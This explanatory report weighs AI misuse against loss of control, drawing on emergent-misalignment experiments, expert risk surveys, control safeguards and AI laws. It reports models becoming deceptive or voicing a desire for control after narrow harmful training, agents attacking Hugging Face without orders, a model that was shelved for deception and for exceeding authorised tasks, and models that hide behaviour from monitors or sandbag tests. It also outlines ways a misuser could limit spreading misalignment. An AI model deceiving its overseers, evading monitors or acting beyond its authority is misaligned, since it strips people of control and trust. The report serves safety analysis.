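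Retraining is much harder to deal with. If the agent accepts retraining from whoever has access, its refusals last only until a gang gets that access. If it resists any retraining that it judges harmful, the hospital can't correct it when its judgement is wrong. Omohundro's book-loving agent poses the same problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that researchers usually treat an AI's tendency to preserve its goals as a danger, but that the same tendency might make some kinds of misuse harder.

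A developer could build an AI that accepts retraining but require more than one person to approve any retraining. This might stop a single disloyal employee, but it wouldn't stop a thief who has copied the model or a government that controls all the approvers.

### Training that spreads

Experiments since 2025 suggest that a malicious person who gets past the safeguards might not end up with an obedient AI, although the argument so far has assumed he would. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment.

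*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When the researchers then asked about other topics, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in its training examples.

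In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because the answers were interesting. The fairer figure is 6 per cent, from 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control models. One learned to write secure code, and the other learned to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for a harmless educational purpose. Neither showed the broad effect. Since the second model also learned to write flawed code, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. It seems to have also depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

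Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it extended beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is:

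| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models | Consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters |
| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) | Four large model families, including GPT-4o | Alignment fell in all four |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, and 13 sets of training data | From almost no effect to a very large one, with no clear link to size |

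These results conflict less than they appear to. Domingues and colleagues tested no model larger than the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect to be consistent, and most of their training data wasn't insecure code. The two newest models in their study changed least, which is encouraging. But one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, and the training method may have modified too little of the model to have much effect.

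Researchers also disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona", because it is strongest in text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this view, the bad examples lead the model to act like a villain it had already learned to imitate.

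Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful training switches the model to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representations before that training. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

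The disagreement affects when people can rely on such a model. If training brings out a villainous persona, the model could be hostile in almost any situation, but if similarity to the training data matters most, it will be least trustworthy on the kind of work it was trained for.

Dubiński and colleagues found good evidence that a model trained on harmful examples misbehaves more when a prompt resembles those examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model misbehaved less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard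 test. When they asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 25 per cent.

### Can a malicious person count on a loyal tool?

Someone misusing an AI can probably rely on it to obey for a short, well-defined task. The best evidence is Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o, which was never trained to refuse. It had some serious faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't generally hostile. It became broadly misaligned only after further training on bad advice. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't normally turn it against its operator.

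This also casts doubt on Schreiber and Goldstein's example of a defence ministry that retrains a model to refuse less often and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. That could happen if the new training data also taught the model to behave badly, but training it to refuse less often probably wouldn't cause this on its own.

A criminal who does need to train a model on harmful work has several ways to limit how far the misalignment spreads beyond that work. He could stop early, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 per cent of the narrow task, on average, before the broader misalignment appeared. He could also present the work as legitimate. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with an educational explanation still wrote such code about as often as models trained without one, but did not become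 broadly misaligned by default. Or he could repair the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment they measured, though this may also have made the model less willing to write insecure code.

Researchers developed these methods to help honest developers, but the methods would help the criminal for the same reason. This is a small-scale example of the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

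The criminal still couldn't be sure that the methods had worked. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model could then pass standard tests but still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. His agent might likewise behave well when he tested it and badly during the crime, because the crime would resemble its training. Starting with a well-behaved model wouldn't solve this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose early training had emphasised aligned AI were still susceptible to misalignment when researchers later trained them on harmful advice.

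These experiments mostly counted bad answers to questions. None tested loyalty directly by checking whether an agent working for a criminal would sabotage him. In *An Emergent Mirage* by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful requests hardly changed. The study tested only one model, but if the result holds more widely, emergent misalignment does little to help a criminal with his crime and makes the model's advice on everything else less reliable. Deception was the behaviour that rose most consistently in Domingues and colleagues' study, which is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's own reports.

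Emergent misalignment is a second way Hinton's scenario could go wrong. Training his robots to kill one group of people might also make them hostile to others, even if the robots never reason about power. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control.

This does not deserve much weight yet. Expressing a desire for control in a chat is very different from taking it, and no published experiment here involved weapons or robots. The educational control also suggests that the effect might be weaker if an army's training presented the killing as lawful defence. Any remaining hostility might then appear only in situations resembling the training, which for a robot soldier would mean battle.

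An AI's obedience adds more to the danger from people who want to rule than to the danger from people who only want to destroy. A dictator who knows his AI is unreliable has a reason to hold back, and progress in alignment removes that reason. The few genocidal people Bengio describes need much less control over their AI.

### Reducing both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that researchers should give up on alignment. Alignment could still be worth having, even if it always made misuse somewhat easier, as long as it made a takeover much less likely. They would prefer methods that reduce the risk of takeover without giving anyone finer control over what an AI does.

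Making an AI robust means keeping its behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when someone feeds it misleading inputs. This could reduce both misuse and loss of control, because a robust network agent would be harder to jailbreak and less likely to go wrong by itself. But its goals would also be harder to change if the developer chose them badly.

Another option is AI control, a set of safety measures designed to work even if the AI tries to get around them. The hospital could have a separate system check every command before the agent runs it, and block an order to encrypt patient records whether it came from a gang or from the agent's own reasoning. AI control seems the most useful technical option against both dangers because it doesn't require knowing whom the agent is obeying. But the people running the checks must be trustworthy, so it wouldn't stop a dictator who owns the whole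 system.

For that reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by an AI's designers and by thieves who have copied it, as well as by ordinary users. They also think papers on new alignment techniques should briefly assess how someone could abuse those techniques.

They are most optimistic about social measures, such as slowing the race between companies and requiring outside risk assessments, because these seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other. A company racing its rivals has less time to find out whether its model is plotting anything or who is using it.

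## Which pathway do experts consider more likely or more severe?

Experts disagree about whether a company short of time should work first on misuse or loss of control. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because experts mean different things by the "worse" danger. They may mean the one that comes sooner, the one more likely to kill a great many people, or the one that could do permanent damage.

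Misuse comes sooner than loss of control, since criminals and spies already use AI agents in serious attacks. Geoffrey Hinton calls misuse the more urgent danger, even though he talks mainly about AI takeover.

The other two questions, which pathway is more likely and which is more severe, are harder, and one person can give a different answer to each. In an invented example, misuse has a 10 per cent chance of killing ten million people and loss of control has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. Misuse is ten times as likely, but its expected death toll is one million, compared with 80 million for loss of control. Extinction would also be permanent, but a tyranny set up by misusing AI might be too.

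### Estimates from Hinton and Hubinger

Hinton put the chance that AI takes over at 10 to 20 per cent in a 2025 interview with CBS News, according to TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*. In July 2025 another interviewer asked whether he saw about a 20 per cent risk of something catastrophic happening to humanity within 20 years. He answered "more or less, yes", but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" and that there is no good way to estimate them. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he also agreed that he meant a 20 per cent chance of everyone dying. Hinton therefore used much the same number for a takeover and for everyone dying, although an AI could take control and leave people alive.

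In September 2026, after a former colleague publicly accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and is worried about future systems that can improve themselves.

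Hubinger's remark about alignment suggests that he mainly had loss of control in mind, though his wording could also cover a person ordering the AI to kill everyone. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more they worry. That is some evidence that the fear is sincere and that it persists among people who work closely with the technology. It is weaker evidence for any particular probability estimate, because people who already fear extinction have a special reason to take jobs in AI safety.

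### What surveys have asked

Older surveys seldom separated the two pathways. In 2023, for example, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

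That question covers an AI that kills everyone on a terrorist's orders as well as one that does so against everyone's wishes, so we can't tell from the answers which pathway the researchers feared more. AI Impacts used four different wordings, according to its *FAQ*, and three produced a median of 5 per cent and one a median of 10. It considers the result robust. But Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The results also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on an adapted version of the question.

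*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent. Alignment and control got 4.0 per cent and existential risk 3 per cent. Another 9.9 per cent named "misuse", but the paper uses that word for incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be deliberate.

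These results show what researchers worry about most, but not what they think is likely. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still name fake news as their main concern, because it affects them every day. The answers also date from June and July 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey to rate the two pathways separately. The survey covered 272 specialists in AI risk and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody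 takes extra precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no extra precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | About 17% | 9% |

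Misuse ranks slightly above misalignment here, but the difference is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) includes the estimate for misalignment. The two risks were also rated by different experts, since experts rated only the risks in their own fields. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk, and misalignment wasn't in the top five.

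The five-year period lowers the ratings for misalignment relative to misuse. If a takeover requires AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, someone who expects such AI in 2035 would rate misalignment low for 2030 but could still consider it the greater danger.

The survey also doesn't show which pathway would kill more people. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A wave of cyberattacks could therefore qualify without killing anyone. A million deaths and human extinction both belong to the top level, so an expert who expected misalignment to be far deadlier had no way to show it. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 were only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. They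 also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

### How likely is an AI-assisted epidemic?

Forecasters have studied biological misuse in more detail. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biologists and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

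The experts thought that two precautions together could undo nearly all of a rise like this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The first is keeping the most capable models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the second is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

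The institute later asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices tried laboratory tasks with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only about 5 per cent did. Virologists overestimated the most. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent before they knew the results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. They would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

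In this study, an outbreak counted only if it killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or lower, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or higher. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so the 0.3 per cent figure isn't an estimate of misuse, let alone of misuse with AI.

A narrower model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only deliberate attacks by individuals. In the model, the annual chance that such an attack causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent if AI enables another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

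That figure shows how much a ranking by expected deaths depends on the chance of extinction. At 12,000 a year, deaths would total 120,000 over ten years. A 0.01 per cent chance of extinction over the same period would mean 800,000 expected deaths, and Hubinger's estimate of that chance is at least a thousand times higher. Anyone who accepts even a small fraction of his estimate will conclude that extinction matters more than lone attackers. But this calculation gives great weight to a number that nobody knows how to check. It also leaves out states, cyberattacks and coups, so it doesn't compare extinction with misuse as a whole.

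### Which figures can't be compared?

Here are the main estimates with what each one covers:

| Estimate | Who gave it | Outcome | Period | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Hinton, 2025 | AI takes over | None given | AI acting by itself |
| More than 10% | Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not specified |
| 5% (median) | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given | Any use or behaviour of AI |
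| 21% and about 17% | Specialists in AI risk, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | Up to late 2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks (21%), misalignment (17%) |
| 0.2% (median) | Forecasters and biology experts, after the Active Site trial | An outbreak that kills 100,000 or costs $1 trillion | 2028 only | People, on purpose or by accident, with or without AI |

Of the estimates here, only the two from Saeri and colleagues use the same outcome and period, so only they support even a rough comparison of the pathways. Hubinger's 10 per cent and the 0.2 per cent for an outbreak don't show that loss of control is fifty times as likely, because they cover different periods, one of ten years and one of a single year.

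Even over the same period, the two estimates aren't comparable, because they cover outcomes of very different severity. If the 1.5 per cent risk from the 2025 study applied every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14 per cent, which is very close to Hubinger's figure. But the threshold for the epidemic is 100,000 deaths, and extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people.

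### Bengio's four statements

A catastrophe can be divided into steps that are easier to judge. Bengio did this in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023 by asking experts how likely they considered four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation.

- **A.** Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI (one that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks) at a cost a midsize company can afford.
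- **B.** If A is true, someone will intentionally give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example because it forms dangerous sub-goals.
- **D.** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

B is misuse and C is misalignment. Bengio combines the probabilities like this:

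Risk = P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. Bengio suggested that experts fill in their own numbers. The two sets of numbers below are invented and differ only in the chance that someone gives the AI a catastrophic goal.

| | Malice almost certain | Malice unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| A: affordable superhuman AI | 50% | 50% |
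| B: someone gives it a catastrophic goal | 95% | 10% |
| C: someone makes it dangerously misaligned | 50% | 50% |
| D: defences hold | 90% | 90% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | **4.9%** | **2.8%** |
| Risk if nobody makes it misaligned (C = 0) | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Risk if nobody gives it a catastrophic goal (B = 0) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Risk if defences hold only half the time (D = 50%) | 24.4% | 13.8% |

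The chance of malice determines which pathway matters more. If someone is almost certain to give the AI a catastrophic goal, preventing misalignment reduces the risk only from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent. If malice is unlikely, preventing misalignment removes most of the risk. But the defences have the largest effect on the total risk. When the chance that the defences hold falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the risk becomes five times as high in both columns. People who agree about malice and misalignment can therefore still disagree about whether to expect a catastrophe.

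Bengio also writes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble and acts independently, the risk falls by a factor of about 690 in the "malice unlikely" column and about 265 in the other. The second reduction is smaller because so many people would have made an attempt that some would remain even after most lost access.

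The formula makes simplifications that matter for the ranking. It uses the same number for defences against both dangers, although a hospital might be well protected from gangs and badly protected from an agent that already has its passwords. It also counts B as true whether one person tries or ten thousand do, although defences are less likely to hold against ten thousand attempts. B and C can also both be true, as in Hinton's scenario.

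### The case for each ranking

People who put misuse first can argue that their view needs fewer new assumptions. Some people already want to do terrible harm, and AI agents already follow orders, so more capable AI alone would make the danger much greater, even if no AI ever developed an aim of its own. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes eight speakers who made the stronger claim that AI systems are tools with no will of their own and that danger to civilisation therefore comes from human misuse. It also describes seven speakers who feared that a few people with powerful AI could control whole populations, perhaps permanently.

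The claim that AI is only a tool is hard to maintain after hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, but the argument for putting misuse first doesn't depend on that claim. The argument's more serious weakness is that the known cases are better evidence of how often people misuse AI than of how bad the worst case would be. Most criminals want money and gain nothing by killing everyone.

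Loss of control could happen even if nobody had bad intentions, whereas misuse requires a malicious person, whom others might deter, arrest or refuse to help. A misaligned AI could come from any ordinary developer or operator, and far more people use AI for ordinary work than for terrorism. Even a dictator wants some people left to rule, but an AI with a goal indifferent to people might have no use for anyone. If it were also better than people at keeping power, humanity might never get another chance to stop it.

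In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warns that many AI systems could go wrong in the same way at once, because AI companies use similar training methods and may base their systems on very few underlying models. This could undermine the common hope that well-behaved AI systems would keep a bad one in check, as people do with each other.

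These are good reasons to think that loss of control would be harder to recover from. They are weaker evidence that it is likely, because it would still require an AI that can defeat determined opposition and has an aim that leads it to try. Analysts who spoke to ABC News in September 2026 for *What are the top threats posed by AI* disagreed sharply about how likely it is. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University says that existential risk gets media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Peter Slattery of MIT takes the danger seriously but is unsure whether AI can keep improving itself in the way the scenario requires.

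### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei doesn't rank the two pathways, and he writes that nothing in the essay is intended to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027, and to consider what would worry a national security adviser. The country might be hostile. If it followed orders instead, terrorists might use its people to cause destruction, or a dictator might own the whole country and use it to seize power. Amodei also lists economic disruption and the indirect effects of very rapid change.

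He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and wrongly assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn many humanlike personalities from their training text.

Amodei accepts a more modest argument, that AI systems behave in strange ways nobody predicted, that some of this behaviour will persist, and that some of the persistent behaviour will be destructive. An AI might decide that it is in a video game where it has to defeat everyone else, or that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. Neither belief requires a general drive for power. He therefore denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but calls it a real risk with a measurable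 probability. "Measurable" is optimistic, since he gives no number and there is no agreed way to find one.

Amodei also worries about misuse. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, produce a biological weapon. The Active Site trial found no clear sign of this in models from mid-2025, though he was writing about newer ones.

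His approach is useful because the same advance in AI increases all three security risks, so a government that prepares for only one may be badly surprised by the others. But it gives little help to someone who has to divide a fixed budget among the three.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on bottlenecks and resilience

The takeover argument depends on treating AI as a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent being. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone needing to think of them as a separate species.

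In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. For instance, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would simply remove such bottlenecks, and predictions of a rapid takeover seem to depend on that assumption.

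Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society can't rely on every model being aligned or on keeping models away from malicious people. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central. In Bengio's terms, they want to improve D, which has the largest effect on the total in the invented examples. A hospital that can treat patients without its network is safer whether a gang or a misaligned agent shuts the network down, so it can prepare without first deciding which is more likely.

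They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

This distinction is more reassuring about takeover than about cyberattacks. An agent can easily check whether it has broken into a network, but governing a country that resists is about as open-ended as a task can be. Companies and armies can also choose to remove some bottlenecks, and competition gives them a reason to take people out of processes where they slow AI down.

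## What does each pathway require of developers and governments?

Resilience can protect a hospital from both misuse and loss of control, but many of a developer's safeguards work against only one. For example, an agent trained to refuse criminal orders may still lock out the hospital's team without receiving such an order.

### Safeguards for each pathway

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan covers both pathways. Shah and colleagues want to prevent misuse by keeping malicious people away from a model's dangerous abilities. For misalignment, they first try to train a model that doesn't pursue unintended goals, then limit the damage in case that fails. The table follows their plan, except that they list removing dangerous knowledge and strengthening society's defences only as protection against misuse.

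| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Against misuse** | | |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests. | Users can jailbreak the model. |
| User monitoring | The developer looks for people who are trying to get at dangerous abilities, and stops them. | The developer can't see what people do with their own copy of the model. |
| Vetted access | Only approved people can use the most dangerous abilities. | An approved person may turn out to be malicious. |
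| Security of model weights | Very few people can reach the weights on their own, which makes theft harder. | It achieves nothing once the developer publishes the weights. |
| **Against misalignment** | | |
| Better oversight in training | AI helps people judge work that they couldn't check alone, so that training rewards the right behaviour. | The AI that helps may be wrong or misaligned too. |
| Interpretability | Researchers study the model's internal activity to find out what it is doing and why. | Nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably. |
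| Limits on what the AI may do | The operator treats the AI like an employee it doesn't trust and restricts its access. | A restricted AI is less useful, so operators are tempted to loosen the limits. |
| **Against both** | | |
| Monitoring of the AI's actions | A separate system looks for harmful actions, whoever or whatever caused them. | A capable AI or a skilled user may learn to avoid it. |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Neither a user nor the model can use an ability that the model lacks. | It is technically hard and can damage useful abilities. |
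| Stronger defences in society | Hospitals and power companies fix their weaknesses before anyone exploits them. | It is slow, and developers can't do it for them. |

The groups overlap a little. For example, good security for the weights stops thieves and also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to secretly copy itself out.

Monitoring helps against both misuse and loss of control, but the two require different responses. If a gang is asking for help with an attack, the developer can close the gang's account. If the hospital's agent has gone beyond its instructions, closing the hospital's account would only punish the victim, and the developer has to fix the model. Shah and colleagues warn against the most obvious fix, penalising the model in training whenever the monitor catches it, because the model might learn to hide the behaviour and carry on.

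None of this restrains a malicious developer. Shah and colleagues themselves say technical work is only half of what is needed. Without shared standards, companies might compete by cutting back on safety.

### Why can't one test cover both?

A misuse test measures what a person can achieve with a model, while a misalignment test measures what the model does when nobody asks it to cause harm.

In DeepMind's plan, testers first check whether the model has a dangerous ability when no safeguards are in place. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that serious misuse is implausible. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and a separate team tries to defeat them. Real attackers may work at this for much longer than the team can, so the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the model with looser ones.

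A model that can't break into a network when experts push it to won't manage it on its own initiative either. A lack of ability is therefore reassuring about both pathways, as long as the model was really trying. (A deceptive one might do badly on purpose.)

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs separate tests for misuse and misalignment. Testers looking for misuse give the model harmful orders, so they learn little about what it would do with a harmless one. Misalignment tests use ordinary tasks and don't show what a determined criminal could get from the model, so a perfectly obedient model would do very well on them even though a gang could still use it to cause a disaster.

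Testing for misuse can create a risk of loss of control. Developers remove safeguards to measure how much harm a model could help someone do, and OpenAI was doing this when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone who runs a misuse test on a very capable model therefore has to contain the model as if it were misaligned.

In autumn 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

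The safeguard was still worth trying because Kimi is an open-weight model, and people who download it can cheaply train away its refusals. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work, though a skilled group could probably do it. Moonshot also published the size of the effect, which lets outsiders judge how much the safeguard achieved. They can't tell from the score whether Kimi would ever attack a network without orders.

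In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Both problems concern the model's own behaviour, and a misuse test could have missed them.

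In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although the British AI Security Institute thinks the model's hacking ability supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating. OpenAI held back another model because of how it behaved, whereas Astra is safe to offer only if its safeguards against misuse hold.

Withholding a model from release protects customers, but the model can still do damage while the company uses it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released.

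### Should developers publish the weights?

User monitoring and vetted access work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. His main argument is that very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, which keeps most malicious people out, but retraining a published model is cheap. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, so anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that scores 81 per cent on the hacking test.

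Defenders reply that they need the weights too. An open-weight model can help a hospital find flaws in its own network, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't help a city survive an attack. The hospital can run the model without sending confidential data to another company, and no developer can cut off its access or refuse a request because it looks like hacking. Richard Ngo's point about states also applies here, since they will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it.

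The argument that AI also helps defenders is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. A hospital that finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A model that helps attackers and defenders equally could therefore favour the attackers if the weapon is a pathogen.

People also disagree about restricting access because they fear different actors. Restriction makes sense against lone killers and small gangs, but it leaves the best AI with a few companies and the governments that can put pressure on them. Someone who worries mainly about a coup therefore has reason to want capable models to be widely available. But publishing the weights wouldn't give everyone equal power, because a government can run millions of copies and a citizen perhaps one.

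The best argument for caution with the most capable models is that a company can publish a model's weights later if it waits, but can't recall the copies once it has published them. This applies to both misuse and loss of control, because the company would be unable to withdraw the model if criminals were using it or if it turned out to be misaligned.

While it waits, the company could give hospitals and software makers early access so they can fix the flaws they find. The delay would achieve less if a rival published a similar model in the meantime, and it wouldn't satisfy people who think the company itself is the danger.

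### What do the laws cover?

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models, deals with both pathways. The legislature's findings in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of these things:

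- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An AI that helps someone develop a weapon is mostly a case of misuse, and one that evades human control is a case of loss of control. A cyberattack that an AI carries out unsupervised could be either. Leaving that open is sensible because investigators may not know at first whether anyone ordered the attack.

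New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same wording, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated enforcement team in November. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

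The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, from July 2025, requires signatories with the most powerful models to assess four risks. Two are mainly about misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and large, sophisticated cyberattacks. The others are harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

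The next table applies these definitions to some of the hospital cases and two broader ones. The answers are inferences from the definitions' wording and assume the harm is large enough to count.

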